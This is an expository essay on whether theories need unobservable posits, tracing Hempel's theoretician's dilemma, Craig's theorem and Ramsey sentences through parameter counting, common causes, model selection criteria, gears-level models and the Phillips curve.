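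"Knowledge of the maze" can be treated as an intervening variable, in which case it is only a name for the effect of earlier runs. Tolman wanted it to be more than that, because a rat that knows where the food is should be able to get there by a route it has never taken. In a 1946 passage that Hempel quotes, Tolman and two colleagues tried to define a rat's expectation by what the rat would do. Under their definition, a rat expects food at a certain place if, when it is hungry and finds its usual path blocked, it takes the path that points directly to that place.

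Rudolf Carnap had found a difficulty in definitions of this form. In standard logic, an "if ... then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. A rat that has never faced a blocked path would therefore count as expecting food there. Carnap's remedy was to apply the definition only to animals that take the test, and to leave open what the others expect. This is sensible, and Hempel thought it was what Tolman's group had intended, but it means that we can no longer replace "expects" with a description of observable behaviour in every sentence.

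### The theoretician's dilemma

Hempel wanted to know whether scientists could eliminate such words in some other way, and not only in psychology. He turned Hull's question and Skinner's argument into a dilemma about theories in general:

1. The terms and principles of a theory either serve their purpose or they do not.
2. If they serve their purpose, they establish definite connections among observable things. A law that connects those things directly could then replace them, so they are unnecessary.
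3. If they do not serve their purpose, they are certainly unnecessary.
4. Therefore the terms and principles of any theory are unnecessary.

The argument is valid, and nobody is likely to dispute 1 or 3. Hempel called the claim in 2 the "paradox of theorizing", and he began with a case where it is true.

"Wood floats on water and iron sinks" is a poor law. It covers only two materials and one liquid, and it has exceptions, because some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron ball can float. We can form a much better law using specific gravity, which Hempel defines as a body's weight divided by its volume and treats as a hidden property for the sake of the example. A solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. If a litre of water weighs 1 kilogram, water has a specific gravity of 1. A hollow iron ball that weighs 3 kilograms and takes up 4 litres has a specific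 gravity of 0.75, so it floats. A block of dense wood that weighs 1.2 kilograms and takes up 1 litre has a specific gravity of 1.2, so it sinks.

But we could have worked all this out without the hidden property, because "specific gravity" was an abbreviation for weight divided by volume. A solid floats if this quotient is smaller for the solid than for the liquid. The new law has the same scope and accuracy as the old one, and it uses only quantities we can measure with a balance and a measuring jug.

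The replacement works because specific gravity has a complete definition in observable terms. Hempel doubted that this was true of most theoretical terms, though he thought that nobody had proved it either way. Suppose physicists had defined temperature as the reading on a mercury thermometer. Nothing colder than the freezing point of mercury would then have had a temperature, and they would have had to change the definition when they started using other thermometers. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite concluded that a theory cannot grow if its terms have complete definitions. Hempel replied that changing a definition isn't illogical, but he agreed that scientists don't think of their work in this way. They treat the thermometer reading as one symptom of temperature and expect to find others.

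### Craig's method

In 1953 the logician William Craig published a theorem that shows how to eliminate theoretical terms without defining them. If defining them were the only way, the paradox of theorizing would apply to few theories besides the one about floating bodies. Craig's theorem applies to any theory whose axioms a machine could recognise and whose proofs a machine could check, provided that a machine could also tell the theoretical words from the others. Nearly every scientific theory could meet these conditions if someone wrote it out formally. Each theory that meets them can be replaced by another that has no theoretical words but exactly the same observational consequences.

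Take a theory with two axioms: every rat that goes without water gets thirsty, and every thirsty rat drinks. "Thirsty" is the only theoretical word. The construction then goes as follows:

1. A machine works through all the possible proofs from these axioms, starting with the shortest, and writes down what each one proves.
2. It crosses out every result that contains the word "thirsty". What remains is a list of the theory's observational consequences, O₁, O₂, O₃ and so on.
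3. It replaces the nth sentence on the list with n copies of that sentence, joined by "and". The results are the axioms of the new theory.

The theorem depends on the copying because people who use a theory have to be able to tell whether a given sentence is one of its axioms. The list in step 2 does not always allow this. A sentence on the list will eventually appear, but a sentence that hasn't appeared after a million entries may still appear later or may never appear.

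The copies solve the problem because the number of copies records each sentence's place on the list. Suppose someone hands us "P and P and P". We run the machine until it produces its third sentence and compare that sentence with P. If they match, we have an axiom, and if they don't, we can stop looking. (Some sentences can be divided into copies in several ways, but the number of ways is finite, so we can check them all.) The copying doesn't change the content, because "P and P and P" is true exactly when P is.

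For the thirsty rats, the new axioms might begin like this:

- Every rat that goes without water drinks.
- Every rat that does not drink has not gone without water, and every rat that does not drink has not gone without water.
- Every rat drinks or does not drink, and every rat drinks or does not drink, and every rat drinks or does not drink.

Craig's method turns two axioms into an infinite list, although in this case the first sentence on the list would be enough. The method doesn't identify that sentence, and Hempel reports that Craig also proved that no general method can decide whether a finite set of observational axioms would suffice. Craig himself said that his axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". It also seems odd to call the original theory unnecessary, since the method needs its axioms about thirst to produce the list.

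In other cases, no short replacement exists. Suppose a theory about a hidden ranking has three axioms: nothing outranks itself; if one thing outranks a second and the second outranks a third, the first outranks the third; and each thing has something that outranks it. Then above any object there is another, above that another, and so on. The chain can never return to an earlier object, because that object would then outrank itself. So there are at least two things, at least three, at least four, and so on without end. In the ordinary logic that Craig's theorem is about, someone who may not use the word "outranks" has to state these consequences separately, and no finite number of them implies all the rest.

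### Dropping the name but keeping the posit

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a much shorter replacement in the 1920s. His method is to take out each theoretical word, put a variable in its place, and add at the front that there is something for the variable to stand for. The theory of the thirsty rats becomes a single sentence:

There is some state X such that every rat that goes without water gets into X, and every rat in X drinks.

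Hempel notes that a Ramsey sentence has exactly the same observational consequences as the original theory. It is finite and contains no theoretical terms. But it still asserts that something plays the role of thirst, so it avoids the posit "only in letter". Ramsey wanted a theory to be a statement that can be true or false even if nobody has fully defined its terms; he was not trying to get rid of posits. Hempel thought Ramsey's view was perhaps the best way to understand what a scientific theory is.

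The more a theory claims about its posit, the more its Ramsey sentence commits us to. The Ramsey sentence about the rats commits us to almost nothing, because the state X could simply be "having gone without water". Every rat that goes without water is trivially in that state, and if the regularity holds, every rat in that state drinks. The sentence is therefore true whenever the regularity is, as one would expect if thirst is only an intervening variable. The Ramsey sentence for the particle theory of gases commits us to more, at least if words such as "move" and "collide" keep their ordinary meaning, because it is true only if a container of gas is full of things that move about and collide with its walls.

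### A lump that smells of garlic

Craig's replacement keeps everything that an observer could deduce from the original theory. Hempel objected that scientists do more than deduce. His example is a simplified theory of white phosphorus with five symptoms. White phosphorus always smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. It also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in air warmer than 30°C. Hempel counts "white phosphorus" and "ignition temperature" as theoretical terms and the other terms as observable.

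Suppose a chemist finds a lump with all five symptoms. Other substances have one or another of them, so she can't deduce that the lump is white phosphorus. But the symptoms are independent, and it would be a strange coincidence if this lump had all five for unrelated reasons. She concludes that it is probably white phosphorus and predicts that it will catch fire if the air gets warmer than 30°C.

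Craig's method doesn't help her with this. The theory specifies what follows if something is white phosphorus, but it includes no observable condition that would prove that something is. Its only observational consequences are therefore empty truths such as "a lump catches fire or it does not". Craig's axioms for this theory are an infinite list of such truths, which does not include the prediction about the fire.

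The example is weaker than it looks. Chemists presumably learned when white phosphorus ignites by watching lumps with these symptoms catch fire. A critic of posits could have recorded that regularity directly and made the same prediction as the chemist. But he would have to add the regularity himself, because Craig's method does not supply it. He would also have to decide what to predict about a lump with only four of the symptoms, or with some new one. The chemist decides such cases by asking how likely the lump is to be white phosphorus, a question the critic has given up.

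*Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* (1985), a Berkeley dissertation, rejects Hempel's objection about induction but reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Instrumentalists hold that theories are only tools for getting from some observations to others, and Craig's theorem seems to support them. The dissertation considers ten accounts of explanation and argues that, under each, Craig's replacement can fail to explain things the original theory explained.

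The original theory gave a thin explanation of why rats drink after going without water. In Craig's version, this regularity follows from an axiom that consists of the same regularity, repeated as many times as its place on the list requires. The deduction is valid, but it explains even less than the candidate's dormitive virtue.

### What is wrong with the dilemma

The false premise is premise 2, that a theory is unnecessary if it serves its purpose. Hempel concluded that this premise assumes a theory's only purpose is to deduce some observations from others. He also wanted a theory to support inductive predictions, be economical, and suggest new research. The dissertation adds explanation to that list.

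Another of Hempel's examples shows that we want more from a theory than the ability to deduce observations from it. Let L be everything that psychologists have observed about learning, and let P be the axioms of some unusual geometry, with all their terms left meaningless. A theory consisting of P and the statement "if P, then L" implies every known fact about learning, yet nobody would accept it as a theory of learning.

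A determined instrumentalist can still hold on to 2. He can say that economy and suggestiveness are conveniences, that he never wanted explanations, and that he will record inductive regularities one by one as he meets them. Craig's theorem shows that this position is consistent, but it would be very hard to do science from it, because the infinite list is derived from the theory he wants to discard.

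The dilemma still holds for intervening variables, which we can keep or drop as we please. It also rules out one argument for hypothetical constructs. Their defenders cannot say that we have to posit M to derive the observable consequences, since Craig's axioms have the same consequences and do not mention M. The defenders have to point to something else that M does.

However, Hempel noted that a term can refer to something real even if we could define it away. The hollow iron ball has a specific gravity of 0.75 whether or not anyone uses the term "specific gravity".

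## When does a hidden variable make a theory simpler?

A hidden variable adds one more thing that a theory supposes to exist, but it may reduce the number of adjustable parameters, which are the constants fitted to the data. The theory is then more complex by one count and simpler by the other. Whether the number of parameters falls depends mostly on how many observable things the variable connects.

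### One cause and one effect

Suppose a rat either has or has not gone without water (A), and then either drinks or does not (B). Describing directly how B depends on A takes two numbers: the probability that the rat drinks if it has gone without water, say 0.8, and the probability that it drinks if it has not, say 0.2.

Now put a hidden yes-or-no state, thirst (M), between A and B. This takes four numbers. Two are the probabilities that a rat becomes thirsty with and without A, and the other two are the probabilities that it drinks if it is thirsty and if it is not. Writing P(B|A) for the probability of B given A, we get

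P(B|A) = P(M|A) × P(B|M) + P(not M|A) × P(B|not M)

and a matching equation for rats that have had water. Two equations can't fix four unknowns, so infinitely many settings give the same result. Here are three of them:

| Thirsty after going without water | Thirsty otherwise | Drinks if thirsty | Drinks if not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

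Every row gives the same drinking frequencies, 0.8 and 0.2. In the top row, thirsty rats always drink, but going without water does not always make a rat thirsty. In the middle row, going without water always makes a rat thirsty, but thirsty rats sometimes refuse to drink. We can't tell which row is right by counting how many rats drink. The hidden state doesn't improve the fit either, because the direct description can already match any pair of frequencies exactly. Skinner's argument for leaving out the middle link is strongest in this case.

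The count changes if the cause and the effect have more levels. With four levels of deprivation and four of drinking, a direct table needs 12 numbers, three for each level of deprivation. With a yes-or-no thirst variable between them, the theory needs only 10.

### Miller's thirsty rats

The psychologist Neal Miller replied to Skinner in 1959 with a case that has several causes and several effects. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution, and can then measure how much the rat drinks, how often it presses a bar to get water, or how much bitter quinine must be added to the water to stop it drinking. Without thirst as a variable, a theory needs nine relations, one from each treatment to each measure. If all the treatments work through thirst, it needs only six, one from each treatment to thirst and one from thirst to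 each measure.

Connecting m causes to n effects takes m × n direct relations but only m + n relations through a shared link. With one cause and one effect, the shared link adds a relation. With two of each, both arrangements take four relations, and with ten of each, direct connections take 100 while the shared link takes 20.

The saving is risky because the treatments and measures may not be related in this way. Suppose, for simplicity, that each measure rises in proportion to thirst. A day without water makes a rat drink 12 millilitres more and press the bar 60 more times, and an injection of salt makes it drink 6 millilitres more. If both treatments work only through thirst, the injection must add half as many presses, or 30. Someone who keeps the relations separate has no reason to expect 30 rather than 5 or 500. Because thirst lets us predict the fourth result from the other three,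 it can be worth positing even in the two-by-two case, where it saves no relations.

Measures of this kind do not always agree. In 1950 Miller, C. J. Bailey and J. A. F. Stevenson reported that rats with damage to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, ate more than normal rats when food was freely available but would not work as hard to get it. A single variable called "hunger" would have to be both higher and lower than normal in these rats. The experimenters needed at least two variables, and each one they added offset some of the simplification.

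It can also be hard to agree on what to count. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a dispute over chimpanzees that avoid being seen or heard when they reach for food an experimenter might take away. Some psychologists think the chimpanzees form beliefs about what the experimenter can see. Sceptics think they have only learned how to respond to the experimenter's behaviour. Both sides appeal to simplicity. The sceptics point out that everyone already accepts that chimpanzees can represent behaviour, so mind reading is an extra ability. Their opponents reply that mind reading explains many experiments at once, while the sceptics need a new rule for each. The encyclopedia adds that a single process may be more complicated than the several it replaces, so a theory with a common cause is only sometimes simpler.

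### Common causes and screening off

Hans Reichenbach gave a general account of such cases in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death. His common cause principle holds that if two events happen together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause that explains the correlation.

His example is a travelling theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady each fall ill now and then, and they tend to fall ill on the same nights, because they eat at the same restaurants and sometimes share tainted food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) puts numbers on this. The food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if the food is bad and 0.1 if it is not. Given bad food, the actors' illnesses are independent, so both fall ill with probability 0.8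 × 0.8 = 0.64. Given good food, the figure is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Over all nights, the probability that both are ill is therefore

0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.073

Each actor is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on only 2.89% of nights (0.17 × 0.17).

Bad food meets one of Reichenbach's conditions by making each illness more likely. He also required that the correlation disappear once we know whether the cause was present. If we already know that the food was bad, learning that the leading man is ill doesn't change the probability that the leading lady is ill. In Reichenbach's terms, the food "screens off" one illness from the other.

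With two actors, the hidden cause makes the theory longer. A table of who falls ill has four possible combinations, whose probabilities add up to 1, so it needs three numbers. The theory about food needs five: how often the food is bad, and two probabilities for each actor. The comparison reverses as we add more actors, or more symptoms of a disease. A full table of k yes-or-no symptoms needs 2^k − 1 numbers, while a theory with one hidden yes-or-no cause needs 2k + 1.

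| Symptoms | Full table | One hidden cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 21 |

This saving depends entirely on screening off. If the symptoms were still correlated among people with the disease, and among people without it, the theory might need a full table for each group. With ten symptoms, that would take 2,047 numbers, about twice as many as a theory without the disease needs.

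Not every common cause meets the condition. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory where a process makes a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. The process causes both, but even when we know it is running, the chemical and the pollutant appear together with probability 0.8, not the 0.64 we would expect if they were independent. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. That is a good answer if Reichenbach's principle is meant to describe the actual world, but not if it is meant to follow from the concept of a cause. Pairs of entangled particles in quantum mechanics pose a more serious problem, since physicists can produce them. In more ordinary cases, two effects may share two causes, and then knowing about only one cause is not enough to make the effects independent.

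Screening off can also help us detect an intermediate link between a single cause and its effects. In *Black box inference* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed an empirical test of whether to posit such links, and applied it to an experiment on conditioning and to the dispute over chimpanzees. Suppose that 80% of rats deprived of water are thirsty. A thirsty rat drinks with probability 0.9 and, independently, presses the bar with probability 0.9. For deprived rats that aren't thirsty, both probabilities are 0.1, again independently. Overall, 74% of the deprived rats drink and 74% press. If deprivation led to drinking and pressing by separate routes, about 55% would do both, but with thirst as the intermediate link, 65% do.

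An excess like this suggests that the two responses share something besides the deprivation. It doesn't prove that deprivation caused this shared state, since some rats may be livelier than others. The excess disappears if deprivation makes every rat thirsty, because all the deprived rats are then in the same state. Skinner had this case in mind, where the cause fully determines the middle link.

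### How to refute a common factor

The same reasoning works for quantities that come in degrees, such as test scores. Suppose that people take four tests, and that their scores are correlated only because one general ability affects all four. Psychologists call the strength of this effect on a test its "loading". With every score measured on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

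r₁₂ = l₁ × l₂

Multiplying r₁₂ by r₃₄ then gives the product of all four loadings, and so does pairing the tests in either of the other two ways. The theory therefore requires

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

This is the tetrad condition, which Charles Spearman used in the early twentieth century in arguing for a general factor of intelligence. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the three products are:

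- 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
- 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
- 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

Suppose that tests 1 and 2 both rely on vocabulary, and that this raises their correlation from 0.72 to 0.85. The first product becomes 0.357 and no longer matches the others. If the difference is too large to be sampling error, a single factor can't explain the scores, whatever loadings we choose. We can therefore refute the claim that general ability alone accounts for the correlations without ever observing that ability.

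The theory can be tested because it uses four loadings to account for six correlations. With three tests there are three loadings and three correlations, so apart from some extreme cases we can always find loadings that fit. The counts also tied in the case of three symptoms, at 7 each. A psychologist could save the four-test theory by adding a factor for vocabulary, but the theory would then rule out less, because the new factor needs its own loadings.

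### Paying for extra parameters

So far we have compared theories by counting parameters, but the theory with more parameters usually fits the data better, and we need some way of weighing the two. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed one in the 1970s. His criterion gives a model the score

log P(data | best-fitting parameters) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, the logarithm is natural, and higher scores are better. (Many textbooks multiply this by −2, so that lower scores are better.)

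We deduct k because parameters chosen to fit a sample partly fit its chance features. In large samples and under standard assumptions, this raises the average fit to the old data by k/2 above what the best possible parameters would give, and lowers the average fit to a new sample of the same size by k/2 below it. Subtracting the total, k, from the fit to old data therefore gives an estimate of the fit to new data.

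Sober's *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* illustrates the criterion with invented data on lung cancer. Out of 1,000 people in each group, 3 get cancer among those with neither exposure, 20 among those exposed only to asbestos, 30 among those who only smoke, and 50 among smokers exposed to asbestos. A model with four parameters fits these figures perfectly. A model with three, in which smoking and asbestos each add a fixed amount to the risk, fits almost as well. It lowers the logarithm in Akaike's formula by only about 0.05 and the deduction for parameters by 1, so it gets the better score. Dropping asbestos from the model lowers the deduction by another 1 but the logarithm by almost 10, which makes the score worse.

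In a 1994 paper, Malcolm Forster and Sober used Akaike's theorem to argue that scientists should care about simplicity because simpler theories are less likely to fit noise and so often predict better. They also argued that we can estimate how much fit to give up for each parameter we remove. John Norton, in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, calls this quite a revelation for philosophers of science, who had tended to treat simplicity as an obscure metaphysical notion while statisticians had been building it into their rules.

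This gives us a reason to use a hidden variable but not, by itself, a reason to believe in it. Akaike's criterion estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same population, and Sober notes that we can sometimes expect a model we know is false to predict better than one we know is true. This can happen when the false model is simple and only slightly wrong, while the true one has many parameters that we can't estimate accurately from a small sample. Sober therefore calls the criterion instrumentalist. Van Fraassen could use it to choose a theory that includes thirst and remain agnostic about whether thirst exists.

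Bayesian statisticians compare models by a different quantity, the marginal likelihood:

P(data | model) = ∫ P(data | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here θ stands for the parameters, and p(θ) is how plausible each setting was before the data came in. The formula averages the fit over all the settings, instead of using only the best one. Suppose a coin lands heads 6 times in 10 tosses. The hypothesis that it is fair gives the exact sequence a probability of about 0.00098. A model that allows any bias gives it 0.0012 at its best setting, a bias of 0.6. But if every bias was equally plausible beforehand, the model's average is only 0.00043, because most biases fit badly, so the fair-coin hypothesis does better. With 9 heads, the flexible model does better by a factor of about 9.

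The integral is often hard to compute. A common approximation to its logarithm is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

log P(data | best-fitting parameters) − (d/2) log n

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. With 1,000 patients, each parameter costs about 3.5, compared with 1 under Akaike's criterion. For ten symptoms, the full table has 1,002 more parameters than the theory with one hidden disease, so by BIC it would have to improve the logarithm by about 3,460 to come out ahead.

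### When the data do not fix the parameters

Both penalties assume that enough data would determine every parameter, which is often false when a model has hidden variables. In the example of the rats with one cause and one effect, counting parameters gives the model with thirst an Akaike score 2 lower than the direct model's. Yet the two fitted models give the same probability of drinking for every future rat, so they must be equally accurate. The formula penalizes the model with thirst too heavily because the probability of the data depends on only two combinations of its four parameters.

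The problem can be harder to see. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, consider a model in which the observations come from two hidden groups, each following a bell curve of known width. Its three parameters are the two averages and the share of observations from the first group. The BIC formula predicts that twice the log marginal likelihood, measured against the true distribution, will fall by 3 for every unit increase in log n. When they simulated data from two well-separated groups, it fell by 2.98.

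They then simulated data from only one group, and it fell by 1.62, close to the 1.5 that a more exact theory predicts. The standard penalty was therefore about twice what it should have been. When only one group exists, the model can describe it by giving both groups the same average, whatever their shares, or by putting everyone in one group, whatever the other group's average. Many settings therefore fit well, so averaging over settings penalizes the model less than it normally would.

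The right penalty for a second group therefore depends on whether that group exists, which is what we were trying to find out. Drton and Plummer deal with this circularity by averaging over the possible answers, weighted according to the data. They acknowledge that the ordinary BIC is still widely used for hidden-variable models, and that in many of them it finds the right number of groups or factors as the sample grows. But the usual argument for it doesn't apply. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) makes the same point about exploratory factor analysis, in which researchers look for an unknown number of factors behind a set of measurements.

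Counting parameters does not always reveal in advance whether the data can determine their values. *Variable Selection for Latent Class Analysis* (2015) notes that the usual condition for the data to determine a model with several hidden classes is necessary but not sufficient. For example, four yes-or-no symptoms give a table with 15 free numbers, and a hidden cause with three possible states needs only 14 parameters, yet a continuous range of parameter values gives exactly the same table.

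### Different hidden causes, same data

Even when a hidden variable saves parameters and passes every test, we may not know what it is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from child development. Children start sorting objects into categories at around 18 months, about the same age they start asking for the names of everything. The correlation is evidence of a common cause. Some psychologists think the cause is a new way of representing the world, but the correlation would be the same if something else linked the two changes.

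Screening off also doesn't establish the direction of causation. In the chain from deprivation through thirst to drinking, thirst screens off deprivation from drinking, just as the tainted food screens off one actor's illness from the other's. But thirst is not a common cause of deprivation and drinking, since it doesn't cause the deprivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns against inferring a common cause from screening off, and against assuming that every common cause screens off its effects from each other.

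With two or more factors, we also have to choose how to define them. Suppose that two independent factors, verbal ability and numerical ability, explain the scores on a set of tests. We can explain the same scores by a general ability and a leaning towards words over numbers, which we get by taking the sum and difference of the original factors and rescaling them. The number of factors and the correlations between the tests stay the same. Factor analysts call this a rotation, and they usually choose the one that is easiest to interpret.

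The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck concludes that model selection shows the advantages of using intervening variables but does not give us a way to test for them. This seems right about model selection criteria, though the tetrad condition and Sober's two-response case show that data can at least count against some arrangements of hidden variables.

The surviving arrangements can be very different. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson reported that test scores could show Spearman's pattern without any general ability. Suppose everyone has 10,000 tiny abilities, all independent and equally important, and a score is the sum of the abilities the test uses. Test 1 uses a random 81% of them, test 2 uses 64%, test 3 uses 49% and test 4 uses 36%. The scores are correlated because the tests use some of the same abilities, and the correlation between any two tests is very nearly the square root of the product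 of their percentages. For tests 1 and 2 this is √(0.81 × 0.64), or 0.72, the same as before. The other five correlations also match, so the three products are again 0.3024.

Spearman's theory has one general ability and four loadings, while Thomson's has 10,000 abilities and four percentages. Spearman's is far simpler if we count abilities, but the two theories have the same number of adjustable parameters and fit the correlations equally well. We could not find out which is true by giving the same four tests to more people.

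## Does knowing the mechanism help to predict and control?

John Wentworth's essay *Gears vs Behavior* (2019) describes a mechanical version of the choice between Spearman's and Thomson's theories. A closed box has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Contestants get hundreds of thousands of measurements of both and write programs to predict the wheel's motion. The winning program predicts it almost perfectly, but we can't learn from it what is inside the box, which could be three gears or five.

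The two boxes behave alike because of how gears mesh. When gears stand in a row, a tooth that passes on one pushes along a tooth on the next, so the same number of teeth go by on every gear each second. It follows that

wheel speed / crank speed = teeth on the first gear / teeth on the last gear

The gears in between affect only the wheel's direction, not its speed. The direction reverses wherever two gears meet, which happens at two places in the box with three gears and at four in the box with five, so in both boxes the wheel turns the same way as the crank. If the first gear has 40 teeth and the last has 20, the wheel turns twice for every turn of the crank in either box.

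Wentworth lists cases where the mechanism can't be left out, though Skinner could say it can in everything discussed so far. If someone can open the box, looking at the gears is more useful than a great many measurements. Someone may also attach a motor and turn the crank much faster than anyone did while the data were being collected. Or the box may have a switch on top that disconnects the gears, which nobody has ever thrown. The winning program has no basis for predicting what the switch will do, but a person who can see the gears can work it out.

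The motor example is less clear than the other two. At high speed the teeth might snap, and someone who knows the number of gears but not what metal they are made of would wrongly predict that the wheel keeps turning. Knowing a mechanism extends the range of our predictions, but only as far as the parts behave as we expect.

Wentworth calls a model "gears-level" if it makes claims about the inside of a system that could be false even if everything it implies about outward behaviour is true. This is close to what MacCorquodale and Meehl meant by a hypothetical construct. Wentworth argues that we can learn part of such a model from inputs and outputs, but not all of it. For example, suppose a crank turns a wheel through a closed box. If the wheel's motion depends only on what the crank is doing now, the box probably doesn't contain a flywheel.

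Background knowledge helps too. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found that some faces came up slightly too often. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes considered which manufacturing flaws could have caused this. The last cut is hard to make even, which would leave one axis slightly longer or shorter than the other two, and hollowing out the pips removes more material from the six than from the one. Jaynes found that these two flaws explained all the bias of the white die, provided that its 3–4 axis was the short one, which anyone who found the die could check with calipers.

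### What it costs to open the box

*Gears vs Behavior* concedes that a model without gears can predict very well if data are abundant and conditions don't change. In a second essay, *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, Wentworth argues that finding the gears is an investment. His example is a maze. Trying paths until one works is fine for someone who needs to get through it once, but someone who has to find many routes through it should look for a long chain of walls with a single gap, because every route from one side of the chain to the other must use that gap. If the search takes an hour and cuts each later problem from ten minutes to two, it has saved time overall by the eighth problem.

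People don't seem to learn the mechanism unless they have to. Wentworth describes an experiment in which groups slid weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They found good settings by trial and error but got hardly any better at predicting how untried settings would do. He expects they would have learned more if they had worked with many different wheels, though the experiment did not test this.

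Others think learning the mechanism usually isn't worth the effort. In *When Gears Go Wrong*, a talk to readers of the forum where Wentworth publishes, mr-hire recommends learning mechanisms only in one's main field and for one's most important problems. Elsewhere, he says, it is enough to know what kind of problem a theory addresses and what kind of answer it gives, and to find an expert when the details matter. He says this gives 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort, which is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. A listener objected that without knowing some of the mechanism, it is hard to tell whether a theory applies to the problem at all.

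There is also a dispute about whether having gears is a matter of degree. Wentworth says it isn't. As soon as we divide one box into two smaller ones, and have checked that nothing passes between them by a hidden route, we can predict what the second will do when someone takes a hammer to the first. Some of his readers reply that every gear is itself a box that nobody has opened. They add that an equation for the rolling wheel has more gears than a list of good settings and fewer than the physics behind the equation. Both sides seem to be right about something. The first division does allow a new kind of prediction, but how many changes a model can cope with depends on how many divisions it has and where they are. (How much detail a good explanation needs is a further question.)

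### The Phillips curve

The best-known real case comes from economics. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage*, compared unemployment in the United Kingdom with the yearly change in money wages from 1861 to 1957. Later economists often put prices in the place of wages. For the years up to 1913 he fitted the curve

y = 9.638 × x^(−1.394) − 0.9

where x is the percentage of workers unemployed and y is the percentage by which wages rise in a year. With 2% unemployed, wages rise by about 2.8%, and with 5% unemployed they rise by only 0.1%. The curve had exceptions, mainly between the wars. In 1921, for example, unemployment jumped from 2.6% to 17% and wages fell by 22.2%. But the figures for 1948 to 1957 lay close to a curve drawn from data that ended before the First World War. According to Humphrey (1986), in *From Trade-offs to Policy Ineffectiveness*,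 many people read it as a stable menu from which a government could choose. If a country wanted less unemployment, it could have it by accepting more inflation.

Milton Friedman told the American Economic Association in December 1967 that higher inflation would not keep unemployment low for long. Edmund Phelps had published a similar analysis shortly before. *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address* (Hall and Sargent, 2017) quotes Friedman's summary: "A rising rate of inflation may reduce unemployment, a high rate will not." Both men reasoned from what individuals expect. Inflation stimulates business only while it surprises people, and people who live with it for years come to expect it.

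Robert Lucas turned this into a general criticism of economic forecasting. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), imagined sellers in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price of his own goods but not the general level of prices. When his price goes up, he can't tell whether people want more of his goods, in which case he should produce more, or whether all prices are rising, in which case he should not. So he assumes a bit of each and produces somewhat more. Over the whole economy,

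output above its normal level = s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose s is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. In years when inflation happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above normal, and a statistician with decades of such data will find a reliable trade-off. If the government then aims for 4% every year, it gets the extra 1% at first. Once people expect 4%, the term in brackets is zero and the gain disappears. To get it back, the government has to raise inflation to 6%, and then to 8% once people expect 6%.

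The number s isn't fixed either. In Lucas's model it is proportional to

τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² measures how much prices vary from market to market and σ² how unpredictable the general price level is. If the two are equal, the fraction is 1/2. If a new policy makes σ² three times as large, the fraction falls to 1/4 and the same surprise has half the effect, because sellers have learned to put most price changes down to inflation.

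Lucas argued that the success of the forecasting models of his day in predicting the next few months was no evidence about what would happen under a different policy, because people change how they make decisions when the policy changes. Hall and Sargent recall that Sargent used to explain the point with American football. A team has four attempts to advance the ball ten yards, and often kicks the ball away on the fourth. In the records of past games, teams almost never kick on the third attempt. If the league allowed only three attempts, teams would start to kick on the third, and a forecaster who relied on the records would fail to predict this, however many games he had studied.

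Events in the 1970s roughly matched what Friedman and Phelps had predicted. In the United States, unemployment averaged 3.5% in 1969, with inflation at about 5.5%. By 1975 both had risen, unemployment to 8.5% and inflation to about 9%, which movement along a single Phillips curve would not produce. The prediction counts for more because Friedman and Phelps made it beforehand. But the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and some economists blamed oil rather than expectations, so the episode does not isolate the effect of expectations.

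Other evidence is mixed. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, studied more than a century of British data and almost a century of American data. They found large shifts in the wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed, above all in 1914 and the late 1960s, when countries gave up fixed monetary standards. This is what one would expect from Lucas's argument. But Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, looked at the years after October 1979, when the US central bank under Paul Volcker set out to lower inflation. He found little sign that the change of policy had directly altered the Phillips curve, at least until 1982.

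Wentworth describes the Phillips curve as a statistical model with no gears, which is a little unfair to Phillips. He began his article with a mechanism, in which employers who are short of workers bid wages up, and he used it to explain some of the exceptions to the curve. He also thought that the cost of living would affect wages only when import prices rose very fast. His mechanism left out what people expect prices to do, which was the part that mattered in the 1970s. An economist who had looked only for some mechanism behind the curve would have found Phillips's and might have trusted the curve more.

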